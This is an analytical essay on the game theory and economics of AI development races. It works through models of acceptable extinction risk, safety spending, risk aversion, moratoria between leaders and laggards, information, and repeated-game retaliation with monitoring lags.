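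Counting future generations can make the decision-maker either more or less careful. In Jones's infinite-growth case with a γ of 2, discounting the future much less lowers the acceptable extinction risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but raises it from 30 to 91 per cent if AI does. Jones adds up everyone's welfare, and longer lives both benefit every later generation and enlarge the population. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling lifespans doubles the population, so his decision-maker would accept up to a 50 per cent chance of extinction in exchange for doubled lifespans.

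Many people would reject that conclusion because they do not think adding people makes up for a risk to everyone. The blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* shows how much the acceptable risk depends on the value given to a larger population. In Jones's original model, the acceptable risk is about 30 per cent when AI brings longer lives. If AI instead doubles population growth from 1 to 2 per cent a year, this rises to 52 per cent when welfare grows in proportion to population. It is only 36 per cent when each additional person adds less welfare than the last, and 8 per cent when that contribution shrinks faster.

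Even among people alive today, the same gamble can suit some and not others. Suppose AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 per cent a year at an annual risk of 2 per cent, and γ is 2. By the formula in Jones's first model, someone with average American consumption would want to stop immediately. Someone with half as much would want to continue for more than five years, accepting a total risk of about 10 per cent. Bostrom makes a similar point about the old and the sick, who have less to lose by hurrying.

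### Paying to reduce the risk

Even when a risk is worth taking, it can make sense to spend money reducing it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that somebody will develop AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's economic output per person.

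In his main case, γ is 2 and there is a 1 per cent chance of extinction over the next decade. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of people.

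Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly because the risk was tiny or the spending achieved little. These figures cover only people alive today. Giving weight to one future generation of the same size raises the main figure to 29.5 per cent.

The value of a year of life rises with wealth in all these models, so richer societies should be willing to give up more for safety. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) therefore argue that faster technological progress can reduce the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, because people become willing to pay for protection sooner. They make an exception for sufficiently extreme policy failures. A race between rivals might well be such a failure, because each would have to spend less on safety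 to keep up.

### Adding a rival

An invented example shows how risk aversion affects the choice to race. Consumption is 1 if both sides pause. If either side builds advanced AI safely, the winner's consumption is 10 and the loser's is 0.5. In a catastrophe, each side's consumption falls to 0.01. If both sides race, each is equally likely to win, and the chance of catastrophe is the same as if only one side races.

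Suppose the rival has paused. A side that doesn't care about risk can gain 9 by racing and can lose only 0.99, so it races unless the chance of catastrophe is above 90 per cent. With log utility, winning adds 2.3 to its utility and a catastrophe subtracts 4.6. The loss is twice the gain, so the side races only if the chance of catastrophe is below 33 per cent. With stronger risk aversion (γ = 2), winning adds 0.9 and a catastrophe subtracts 99, which lowers the threshold to 0.9 per cent.

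Above that limit, neither side would break a mutual pause, so the game is a stag hunt. The next table shows which game they play at each chance of catastrophe.

| Attitude to risk | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to risk | below 81% | 81–90% | above 90% |
| Log utility | below 15% | 15–33% | above 33% |
| γ = 2 | never | below 0.9% | above 0.9% |

Even if two governments agree that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, the game they are in depends on how risk-averse they are. With log utility, both would prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause, but with a risk-aversion coefficient (γ) of 2, both would prefer the pause and neither would want to break it.

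Deadlock disappears when γ is 2 because a race is a gamble even if the technology is perfectly safe. Rendall and colleagues list defeat as the first of three dangers of racing, since at most one country can win and it might not be the United States. An even chance of consuming 10 or 0.5 gives an average consumption of 5.25, far more than the 1 from a mutual pause. But when γ is 2, the gamble has slightly lower average utility than the pause, so a side with an even chance of winning would prefer the pause.

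### When losing is almost as bad as catastrophe

A government that prefers a mutual pause may still race because it expects its rival to. How much it must trust its rival before it will pause depends on what happens to the loser of a race. The table keeps γ at 2 and the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent. It leaves out the constant ū, which does not affect the choice, so all the utilities are negative.

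| Loser's consumption | Both pause | I race alone | Both race | I pause alone | Required trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | −10.1 | −10.9 | −11.8 | 9% |
| 0.02 | −1 | −10.1 | −32.5 | −55 | 71% |

In the first row, pausing is better than racing by 9.1 if the rival pauses and worse by only 0.9 if the rival races, so pausing is the better choice if the rival is at least 9 per cent likely to pause. In the second row, the loser's consumption is 0.02, which is almost as bad as a catastrophe. Pausing is now worse than racing by 22.5 if the rival races, and the minimum probability that justifies pausing rises to 71 per cent. If the rival is 50 per cent likely to pause, the same cautious government would pause in the first case and race in the second.

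Risk aversion also lowers enmity, the measure of the winner's advantage in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In the example with a loser's consumption of 0.5, enmity is 0.95 for a risk-neutral side, 0.43 with log utility and 0.02 when γ is 2. The material outcomes are the same, but a cautious side sees much less difference between winning and losing than between losing and disaster. If the range of team capabilities, μ, is 1 and two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, the risk of disaster is 47 per cent when both are risk-neutral, and zero when both have log utility or a γ of 2. But if the loser's consumption is 0.02, enmity is 0.5 even when γ is 2.

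Greater risk aversion can lower or raise the trust required for a pause. Raising γ from 2 to 3 cuts the required trust from 9 to 0.2 per cent in the first row of the table, but only from 71 to 53 per cent in the second. If leaders think conquest is worse than catastrophe, with consumption of 0.01 after a defeat and 0.02 after a catastrophe, the same increase in γ raises the required trust from 92 to 95 per cent, because defeat is now the outcome they most want to avoid.

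Risk aversion therefore favours restraint most when rivals see catastrophe as much worse than losing the race. The effect weakens as the two outcomes become closer in their eyes, because risk-averse rivals also fear pausing alone and losing. If they see losing as worse than catastrophe, greater risk aversion can make a pause less likely.

Modellers often build this ranking into their payoffs. Roussel and colleagues give a side 1 for winning and between 0 and 1 for losing safely, and assume that the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the benefit of winning, so losing is never close to the worst outcome. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, because it treats defeat as an immediate danger and misaligned AI as a future one. That formula leaves out catastrophe, so a country that followed it would have no reason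 to stop, however much it disliked risk.

### Pessimism and worst-case reasoning

A side may support a pause because it is risk-averse or because it thinks catastrophe is likely. In the example, a side with log utility will keep a mutual pause if it puts the chance of catastrophe at 40 per cent. A more risk-averse side, with γ = 2, will keep the pause even if it puts the chance at 2 per cent. If new safety research convinced both that the chance was 1 per cent, the first would want to race and the second would still want to pause.

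Pessimism about other dangers can strengthen the case for building AI. Suppose Jones's second model also included a 0.5 per cent annual risk of extinction from causes such as nuclear war or engineered diseases, and that AI would remove this risk. With a γ of 2 and growth of 10 per cent, the acceptable risk from AI would rise from 4.9 to about 25 per cent. A very cautious person who expected extinction without AI might therefore accept a risk from AI that someone less worried about other dangers would refuse.

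Recklessness may also have little to do with a taste for risk. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) models a winner-take-all contest in which players can make risky moves. If those moves have a low average return, only the player who is behind makes them. An observer of such moves could easily misjudge that player's attitude to catastrophe.

Unlike risk aversion, worst-case reasoning ignores how likely each outcome is. In the example with a rival, the worst result of racing is a catastrophe, and so is the worst result of pausing if the rival might race. A side that considered only the worst case would therefore have no reason to prefer either choice, whereas a risk-averse side with a γ of 2 would pause if it thought the rival at least 9 per cent likely to do the same. Worst-case reasoning favours a pause here only if the rival is certain to keep to it.

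A government can also plan for the worst case when nobody knows the probability of catastrophe. Suppose experts tell a government with log utility that this probability is somewhere between 5 and 40 per cent. If it uses the midpoint, 22.5 per cent, it will want to race after its rival has paused. If it plans for 40 per cent, it will keep the pause, even though its γ is the same.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies this kind of reasoning to a regulator who promises to keep the monthly risk of losing control of AI within a limit, and to delay no stage of development by more than 12 months so that a rival cannot take the lead. Nobody knows how quickly safety research reduces the danger, so Gan requires both promises to hold at every rate the regulator cannot rule out.

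In his numerical example, the final AI system would be about 57 times too dangerous without any safety research, so the risk has to halve nearly six times to meet the limit. At the best estimate of progress, this would take at least 17.2 months even if a company devoted all its computing power to safety. Development would last 18 months at full speed, so the company has 30 months in total. It therefore cannot keep both promises if safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as the best estimate. A regulator who could not rule out progress at half the estimated rate would have to drop one of the promises, even if such slow progress seemed very unlikely. A regulator who was merely risk-averse would consider how unlikely it was, and might still accept the plan.

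## What changes when one side is ahead

Most of the games so far have given both players the same chance of winning, although Gan's regulator limits delays because a rival might take the lead. When one player is ahead, it may be able to take every precaution and still win, while the player behind may have little hope unless it skips precautions. Roussel and colleagues include this difference in their model of a moratorium on superintelligence, released in May 2026 as a preprint without peer review.

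### Four thresholds for pausing

In the model, a leader and a laggard each choose once whether to pause or race. A state's own safe win is worth 1 to it, and its rival's safe win is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and ranges from 0 to 1. Each state loses C in a catastrophe, which has a 15 per cent probability if a racing state wins and cannot happen otherwise.

Racing adds 0.15 to a state's capability. The gap Δ is the leader's advantage before that addition, and σ (sigma) measures how much luck affects the result. If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

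1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

With a gap of 0.2 and a σ of 0.1, the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning. If only the laggard races, the effective gap shrinks to 0.05 and the leader's chance falls to 62 per cent.

A state pauses if C is high enough, but how high C must be depends on what its rival does. Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and let B be 0.15/σ.

- If the rival pauses, a state does better to pause when C is at least (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1.
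- If the rival races, a state does better to pause when C is at least (0.85 × W / 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1.

Since q differs for the leader and the laggard, these two conditions give four thresholds. The laggard's thresholds are higher because it has more to gain from extra speed.

Depending on C, the only equilibrium may be a mutual race or a mutual pause, or the game may be a stag hunt, labeled a trust problem in the tables below. If the gap is large enough, the leader can also pause while the laggard races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

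### Evenly matched rivals

Roussel and colleagues plot the thresholds as curves but don't list the values. The tables in this section give new calculations from their formulas, starting with the case where neither state is ahead.

| σ | W | Both race | Trust problem | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |
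| 0.2 | 1 | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |

When W is 1, C is the gap between losing and catastrophe divided by the gap between winning and losing. A threshold of 1.6 is therefore fairly low. Anyone who thinks the gap between losing and human extinction is at least twice the gap between winning and losing has a C of 2 or more, and would keep a mutual pause. But if σ is 0.1, the same person would race if the rival did, unless their C was above 8.9.

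A larger σ makes a pause easier because extra speed adds less to a side's chance of winning when luck matters more. A lone racer wins 82 per cent of the time when σ is 0.1, but only 68 per cent when it is 0.2.

### A leader that pauses and a laggard that races

The next table keeps W at 1 and σ at 0.1 and varies the gap.

| Gap | Both race | Trust problem | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
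|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | C below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |
| 0.3 | never | never | C below 3.9 | above 3.9 |

A lead gives the laggard more reason to break a mutual pause, so C has to be higher before the pause is stable. But it also makes the leader willing to pause without any assurance, and a laggard that fears catastrophe enough will then pause too. The trust problem disappears once the gap is above about 0.13. This is slightly less than the 0.15 that racing adds, so beyond roughly that gap the laggard can no longer draw level by cutting corners.

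If the gap is 0.2 and C is 2, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Both pause | Only the leader races | Both race | Only the laggard races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's payoff | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Laggard's payoff | 0.12 | −0.26 | −0.20 | 0.21 |

The leader does better by pausing, whatever the laggard does. The laggard does better by racing, because racing against a pausing leader raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. Even then, the leader's pause lowers the chance of catastrophe to 5.7 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if both race.

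The leader could also offer to pay the laggard to pause. Racing gains the laggard only 0.09, so a promise of about a tenth of the prize, paid only if the laggard pauses and the leader wins, would be enough to change its mind. The leader would still expect 0.79, compared with 0.51 when the laggard races. But once it had won, the leader would have no reason within the model to pay, and it would need to know that the laggard had paused.

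These results depend heavily on how much luck matters. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, with the same gap and C, the laggard pauses too.

In this model, even a laggard with almost no chance of winning races if C is low enough. With a gap of 0.5 and a C of 2, racing raises its chance of winning from 0.7 to 2.9 per cent, and the laggard risks a catastrophe only if it wins. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by contrast, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a laggard that is not very capable avoids a risky technology unless it catches up. They expect it to cut corners when it is fairly close behind and the rivals are bitter enemies. Their account seems more realistic, because a hopeless project still costs money and can cause accidents.

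How dangerous a lagging developer is when it keeps racing depends on when its system can do harm. In the pacing equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the follower always races while the leader may pause. In their model, the danger comes only from the most capable system, so the follower adds no danger until it catches up. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might go on to build its own superintelligence after the race. If it did so without improving its precautions, the leader's careful victory might only postpone the danger.

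The state that is ahead may also not be the more cautious one. Roussel and colleagues give both states the same C and leave different beliefs about it to future work. Suppose two evenly matched states put C at 10 and 1, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. The first pauses and the second races. The second then wins 82 per cent of the time, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 15 to 12 per cent. Pausing alone lowers that chance much more when the state that pauses has a strong lead.

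### If the moratorium were a real halt

The "moratorium" in this model lets development continue with perfect safety, so the formulas would change a great deal if a mutual pause meant that nobody built the technology.

Suppose a mutual halt is worth 0 to each of two evenly matched states, the same as losing when W is 1. A state that breaks the halt is certain to win, and its expected payoff is 0.85 − 0.15 × C. This payoff is positive when C is below about 5.7, so a mutual halt is unstable in that range. The states are in a prisoner's dilemma when C is between 2.8 and 5.7, and in deadlock when it is below 2.8. In the original model, a mutual pause becomes stable when C reaches 1.6.

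Whatever the value of C, a state now has no reason to halt while its rival races. If it halted, the rival would be certain to win, and the chance of catastrophe would be 15 per cent, the same as if both raced. The risk therefore doesn't affect the state's choice, as in Tan's model. The leader no longer pauses alone, and the two states no longer both pause without needing to trust each other. Those outcomes exist in the original model only because a state that pauses can still win.

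In *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay based on the paper, the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven writes that a moratorium becomes stable when the expected payoff from racing turns negative. That is true of the halt just described, but not of the published model. In that model, with no gap, a σ of 0.1 and a C of 2, racing alone has a payoff of 0.45, and a state keeps the pause only because careful development has a higher payoff of 0.50.

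The essay's main claim, that a moratorium need not be against a state's interest, still holds when one side is ahead. Above 5.7, neither state would break a real halt that it trusted the other to keep. A halt requires a greater fear of catastrophe than when the sides are even, and it requires trust in both cases. The essay does not predict a moratorium.

### Luck, doubt and the 15 per cent

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a pause becomes more attractive as σ, the amount of luck in who wins, increases. They describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, and conclude that this uncertainty favours a pause. But the two states' chances of winning always add up to 100 per cent, so σ cannot represent a world in which nobody succeeds. A 50 per cent chance that superintelligence was impossible would halve all the differences between the payoffs and leave each state's best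 choice the same.

The 15 per cent is an assumption too. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of researchers, including the 2023 survey that Aarne and Petrie use. In that survey, 38 to 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. But the surveys covered the danger from advanced AI in general, whereas the model's figure should measure the extra danger from racing.

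The formulas use one number for both the danger of racing and the speed a racer gains. For evenly matched states with a W of 1 and a σ of 0.1, the cutoffs are 1.6 and 8.9 when that number is 0.15, and 2.9 and 5.2 when it is 0.05. If only the danger falls to 0.05 and racing still adds 0.15 to capability, the cutoffs rise to 6.8 and about 32. A race that brings a large advantage at a small risk is much harder to stop, and nobody knows how much advantage a given risk would bring.

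C measures only how bad a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues cite polls and official statements as signs that the perceived value of C is rising, but people who come to think a catastrophe is more likely have revised the 15 per cent probability, not C.

### Cutting corners by degrees

An earlier model by Emery-Xu and colleagues is almost the same, except that each state can choose any level of safety between 0 and 1. Its "decisiveness", m, is 1/σ. Enmity works as it does in the model by Armstrong and colleagues and equals W/(1 + C) in the notation used here, so it is one third when C is 2 and W is 1.

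When each state knows the other's capability, Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that the game has exactly one equilibrium in which neither state randomises. This removes the trust problem, but evenly matched states with a σ of 0.1 and a C of 2 each choose a safety level of 0.6, so the chance of catastrophe is 40 per cent. If they could choose only between full safety and a level of 0.85, the same states could keep a mutual pause.

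The difference comes from small breaches. Suppose a win is worth 1, a disaster 0 and a rival's success two thirds, and both states begin with full safety. A state that lowers its safety level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about 0.025, which adds 0.008 to its expected payoff, while the extra risk subtracts only 0.005. A single cut of 0.15 would leave it worse off. So each state makes a small cut, then another in response to its rival's, much as in Polborn's model.

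Under these conditions, evenly matched states take full precautions only if C is at least 4. With a gap of 0.2, the threshold rises to 7.8. If C is 2 and the gap is 0.2, the leader no longer pauses. It chooses a safety level of about 0.77, the laggard chooses 0.66, and the chance of catastrophe is 26 per cent.

Roussel and colleagues defend giving states only two options by saying that governments either pause completely or race. That suits a ban on building superintelligence, which a state either keeps or breaks. But the states that pause in their model are still building it, and they can do so with more or less care. If a moratorium means careful development, the version with small breaches is the better guide. If it means a halt, two options are reasonable, but the payoffs should be those of a world in which nobody builds superintelligence.

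### When rivals do not know who is ahead

These calculations all assume that both states know the size of the gap. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare this case with two others, one in which each state knows only its own capability and one in which neither state knows even its own.

Emery-Xu and colleagues confirm the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that complete ignorance is never more dangerous than private knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues also found that public knowledge is usually more dangerous than private knowledge between bitter enemies, but in their model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. In their main example, where enmity is 0.9 and capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous when m is above 6, and private knowledge is more dangerous when m is below 6.

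The table gives the chance of disaster under public knowledge when neither side is ahead and when one side is far ahead. The payoffs assume an enmity of 0.9.

| Decisiveness (m) | Evenly matched | Leader ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56% | 10% |
| 10 | 78% | 9% |

As m falls, states that know they are close quickly become more careful, because each cut in safety gains them less. A weak state that knows only its own capability changes its behaviour more slowly.

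In the extreme case where the higher score always wins, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk in this example of about 49 per cent whether knowledge is private or public, but 20 per cent with complete ignorance. The 20 per cent figure assumes that only the winner's carelessness matters. If the loser's matters equally, the figure rises to 56 per cent under Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula, because each state bears less of the consequences of its own recklessness and so takes fewer precautions.

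The two values of σ in the tables above, 0.1 and 0.2, correspond to an m of 10 and 5, which fall on opposite sides of the switch at 6. A treaty that made rivals publish their capabilities might therefore increase the danger in one case and reduce it in the other. However, an enmity of 0.9 describes states that see a rival's success as almost as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues found that public knowledge can be safer when enmity is lower and skill matters less, so openness may be a better policy for rivals who fear a disaster much more than each other's success.

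Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a cautious side takes more risks when its rival is less cautious. They assume that democracies care more about avoiding a disaster than autocracies do. In their model, a democracy chooses less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy, because it has to keep up.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use historical races to illustrate the effects of information. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that reliable information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented the race. Their own figures make this doubtful, since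 the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, after learning that it was ahead. The comparison is also limited because building more missiles is different from taking fewer precautions.

Their account of the atomic bomb fits the idea of decisiveness better. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast much more accurately how long the work would take. It increased spending sharply and later went ahead with the first test despite the physicists' worry about the atmosphere. But the war was also spreading, so greater certainty about the technology was only one possible reason for the change.

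## Restraint over time: retaliation and monitoring

In most of the games so far, each side chooses only once. But developers and governments can change course at any time, and each usually finds out eventually what the other has done. A player that breaks a pause may gain at first but lose later, when its rival retaliates.

Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3 for racing alone, 2 for a mutual pause, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for pausing alone. Each player uses a strategy called a grim trigger, which means it pauses until the other races and then races in every later round. A player that breaks the pause gets 3 instead of 2 in that round, but 1 instead of 2 in every later round.

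If there is always an 80 per cent chance of another round, the players can expect four more on average, so cheating costs 4 to gain 1. At 50 per cent they can expect only one more, and the gain and the loss are equal. In general, grim triggers can sustain restraint if the chance of another round is at least

(racing alone − mutual pause) / (racing alone − mutual race).

*Playing Against the Machine* (2026), an experiment in which people play against an AI, applies the same rule. Its payoffs give a threshold of 35 per cent, and the chance of another round is 80 per cent.

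Repetition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a mutual race is still an equilibrium however long the game lasts. With an 80 per cent chance of another round, two players who both use grim triggers each expect a total of 10. If one player always races and the other uses a grim trigger, the racer expects 7 and the other expects 4. If both always race, each expects 5. These payoffs are ranked as in a stag hunt, so restraint still depends on each player believing that the other will start by pausing.

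Restraint also requires that the game have no known end. If both players know that the tenth round is the last, neither can punish the other afterwards, so both race in that round. Nothing they do in the ninth round can then affect the tenth, so they race in the ninth too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### A technology that ends the game

According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation in a repeated game with no known last round. This might not hold for advanced AI, because whoever develops it first may end the contest. Heijnen and Dam (2018), in *Catastrophe and Cooperation*, study a similar problem in climate agreements, where a catastrophe would change the game permanently. They find that patience no longer guarantees that countries can sustain the best outcome, though they may still be able to.

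Abraham and colleagues extend their two-country model to repeated rounds. In each round, both countries choose between baseline and accelerated development. With probability p, AGI does not arrive and they play again. Otherwise, one of them develops it, both receive the payoffs of the one-off game, and the game ends.

In the one-off game, accelerating alone raises a country's expected payoff by G = (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting the cost c. With the numbers used earlier, G is 2 and c is 1, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. In the repeated game, the countries also earn interim profits from ordinary AI products in every round without AGI. Each country earns C if both keep to the baseline and D if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns F.

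Suppose first that each country chooses one strategy and keeps to it until AGI arrives. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium if

((1 − p) / p) × (G − c) < C − F.

If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, C has to exceed F by more than 0.11, so slow development has to bring in more money than accelerating alone. That seems unlikely if faster development leads to better products.

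Retaliation removes that requirement. If both countries use grim triggers, the condition becomes

c + (p / (1 − p)) × (C − D) > (1 − p) × G + p × (F − D).

The left side is what a cheat loses, and the right side is what it gains. If we ignore interim profits, a cheat gains G only if AGI arrives in the one round when it has a head start. After that, both countries accelerate until AGI arrives, so the cheat is certain to lose c. If AGI has a 40 per cent chance of arriving in each round, the cheat gains 0.8 on average and loses 1. Restraint therefore holds in what was a prisoner's dilemma, as long as the chance of AGI in each round is below 50 per cent.

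The next table gives the cheat's loss minus its gain, so restraint holds where the number is positive. In the last two columns, C is 1 and F is 1.5. D is 0.8 where restraint has a higher payoff in the meantime than a mutual race, and 1.2 where it has a lower one.

| Chance of AGI in each round | No interim profits | Restraint more profitable | Restraint less profitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.40 | −0.52 | −0.58 |
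| 40% | 0.20 | 0.08 | −0.28 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 1.97 | −1.27 |

When AGI is likely to arrive soon, restraint fails in every column, because the cheat may win before its rival can respond. When AGI is far off, the result depends on interim profits. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round, the countries can expect nine more rounds of profits first. If a mutual race earns each of them an extra 0.2 per round, that adds up to 1.8, more than the cost c of 1. Both countries then prefer the mutual race, and the game is a deadlock.

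Abraham and colleagues conclude that restraint is stable if AGI is unlikely enough in each round and C is greater than D. Rivals might earn less in a mutual race if they spent heavily to keep up and cut prices to compete. But they might earn more, because both would have better products to sell.

The threat of retaliation weakens as AGI approaches. Abraham and colleagues keep p, the chance of AGI in each round, fixed and leave a changing chance to later work. If both countries knew that AGI would certainly arrive in the next round, they would both accelerate in that round, as in the one-off game, and so would have less reason to hold back in the round before.

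The model also doesn't discount later rounds, so future losses count as much as present ones. A government that cared less about the distant future would give less weight to c and more to a quick win. In the model, accelerating affects which country develops AGI first but not when it arrives, which is an odd assumption about a race.

A "round" is the time a country needs to notice cheating and respond. Suppose AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each month, and there are no interim profits. If the rival takes six months to notice and respond, there is a 47 per cent chance that AGI arrives during the head start, and restraint narrowly holds. If it takes seven months, the chance is 52 per cent and restraint fails. This is why Abraham and colleagues say that punishments work only if countries can detect cheating.

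### Two firms that can change speed

Fudenberg and Koh's September 2026 model of two profit-seeking firms has no rounds. Each firm can change speed at any moment, and neither ever wins outright. In the main version, each firm sees the other's progress immediately.

Racing adds one unit of capability per unit of time. The safety threshold, above which systems are dangerous, rises at a slower speed, g. A firm's profit is

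e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability).

α is the rate at which a firm's own racing raises its profits, and β is the rate at which a racing rival erodes them. When both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β, which is positive because α is larger than β. When both pace, their profits grow at g × (α − β).

The hazard is the rate at which disasters occur above the threshold. It may be constant, or it may rise as the most capable system gets further ahead of safety. To compare the two cases, Fudenberg and Koh calculate an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make a mutual race starting at the threshold worth the same to each firm as it is under the actual hazard. In one of their examples, the actual hazard starts at zero and rises by about 3.2 per unit of time in a race, and the effective hazard is 0.9.

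Two cutoffs then divide the possible outcomes. The middle column sets α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing is an equilibrium, and tied firms never pace forever |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Of the two, only pacing is an equilibrium |

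The lower cutoff is the growth each firm gives up when both slow down instead of racing. The upper cutoff is the growth a firm gives up when it slows down alone, which is higher because the firm loses business to its racing rival.

If the firms discount future profits at a rate (r) of 3, pacing forever is worth 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.4, for each unit of today's profit. With a constant hazard of 0.9, racing forever is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9), or about 0.345, so both firms prefer to pace. With a hazard of 0.4, racing is worth about 0.417, so both prefer to race.

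No threat of punishment can sustain permanent pacing in that second case. A firm that races from a tie is always at the front, so it faces the same danger as in a mutual race, whatever its rival does. Its profits are at least as high, because the rival cannot be further ahead than it would be in a mutual race. The firm can therefore guarantee itself a payoff of at least 0.417.

### Why a leader does not slow down alone

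Between the cutoffs, both firms would rather pace, but neither can bring this about just by slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the problem with a leader that is exactly at the safety threshold and 0.1 units ahead of its rival. The effective hazard is 0.9 and the other numbers are unchanged. If the leader paces while the rival races, the rival catches up after 0.2 time units.

The leader's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has to race too, and it has given up its lead for a short period of safety. Slowing down is then worth 0.3396 per unit of the leader's initial profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start. The difference is small, but it is enough to make the leader race. If the rival instead joins the leader in pacing, slowing down is worth about 0.370 by the same formulas, and the leader does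 better to slow down.

Above the upper cutoff, the danger is great enough that a leader gains from a brief slowdown even if its rival never slows. If two firms are tied and only one slows, the other still sets the level of danger, so the firm that slows gains no safety directly. But its rival is now the leader and so has its own reason to slow down.

Even then, pacing does not always follow. Firms already far above the threshold may lose more than they gain by waiting for safety to catch up, and they become less willing to stop the further ahead of safety they are. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that tied firms facing a constant hazard of 0.9 pause only if safety can catch up within about 0.12 time units, and otherwise race forever. A leader above the threshold may also race further ahead for a while before it pauses, which temporarily increases the danger.

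Faster safety research makes pacing easier because firms give up less growth to stay safe. The table keeps α at 2, β at 1 and the hazard constant at 0.9.

| Speed of safety research (g) | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.90 | Racing only |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Pacing, but not racing |

### When the threat of a renewed race is enough

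Fudenberg and Koh also study grim triggers. Both firms start at the safety threshold and pace, but if either departs from the agreed path, both race forever. They assume the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, so racing is the best reply to a racing rival and each firm would carry out its threat to race. Permanent pacing is then possible if and only if, at every point, each firm does at least as well by continuing to pace as it would in a mutual race.

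That requirement is much weaker than in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where a player compares a mutual pause with racing alone. Here the rival responds immediately, so a firm that cheats never races alone. Instant monitoring therefore removes the prisoner's dilemma. Firms below the lower cutoff are in a deadlock, and firms between the cutoffs are in something very like a stag hunt.

More intense competition can make this threat stronger. If β rises from 1 to 1.9, a rival's progress hurts a firm much more, and a mutual race brings almost no growth in profits. The lower cutoff then falls from 0.5 to 0.05, so firms can sustain pacing at much lower levels of danger. By contrast, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams choose their safety levels once and cannot retaliate, a greater winner's advantage leads to less safety.

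Firms can also sustain arrangements that are profitable but unsafe. Fudenberg and Koh show that, if firms are patient enough relative to the growth that racing brings, they may take turns developing at a risky speed. Both then expect a higher payoff than they would get from pacing. The threat of a renewed race helps firms keep to an arrangement that benefits them, which may not be the safest one for everyone else.

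### How long cheating can stay hidden

Outsiders may not have seen a company's most capable model. In another version of the game, a firm's rival sees its progress only when it deploys a system, after a fixed monitoring lag, L. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing can therefore build a lead of (1 − g) × L before its rival finds out. The rival then retaliates by racing but never closes the gap.

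Keep α at 2, β at 1, g at 0.5 and r at 3, and suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9. Cheating is worth

0.417 − 0.072 × e^(−2.4 × L),

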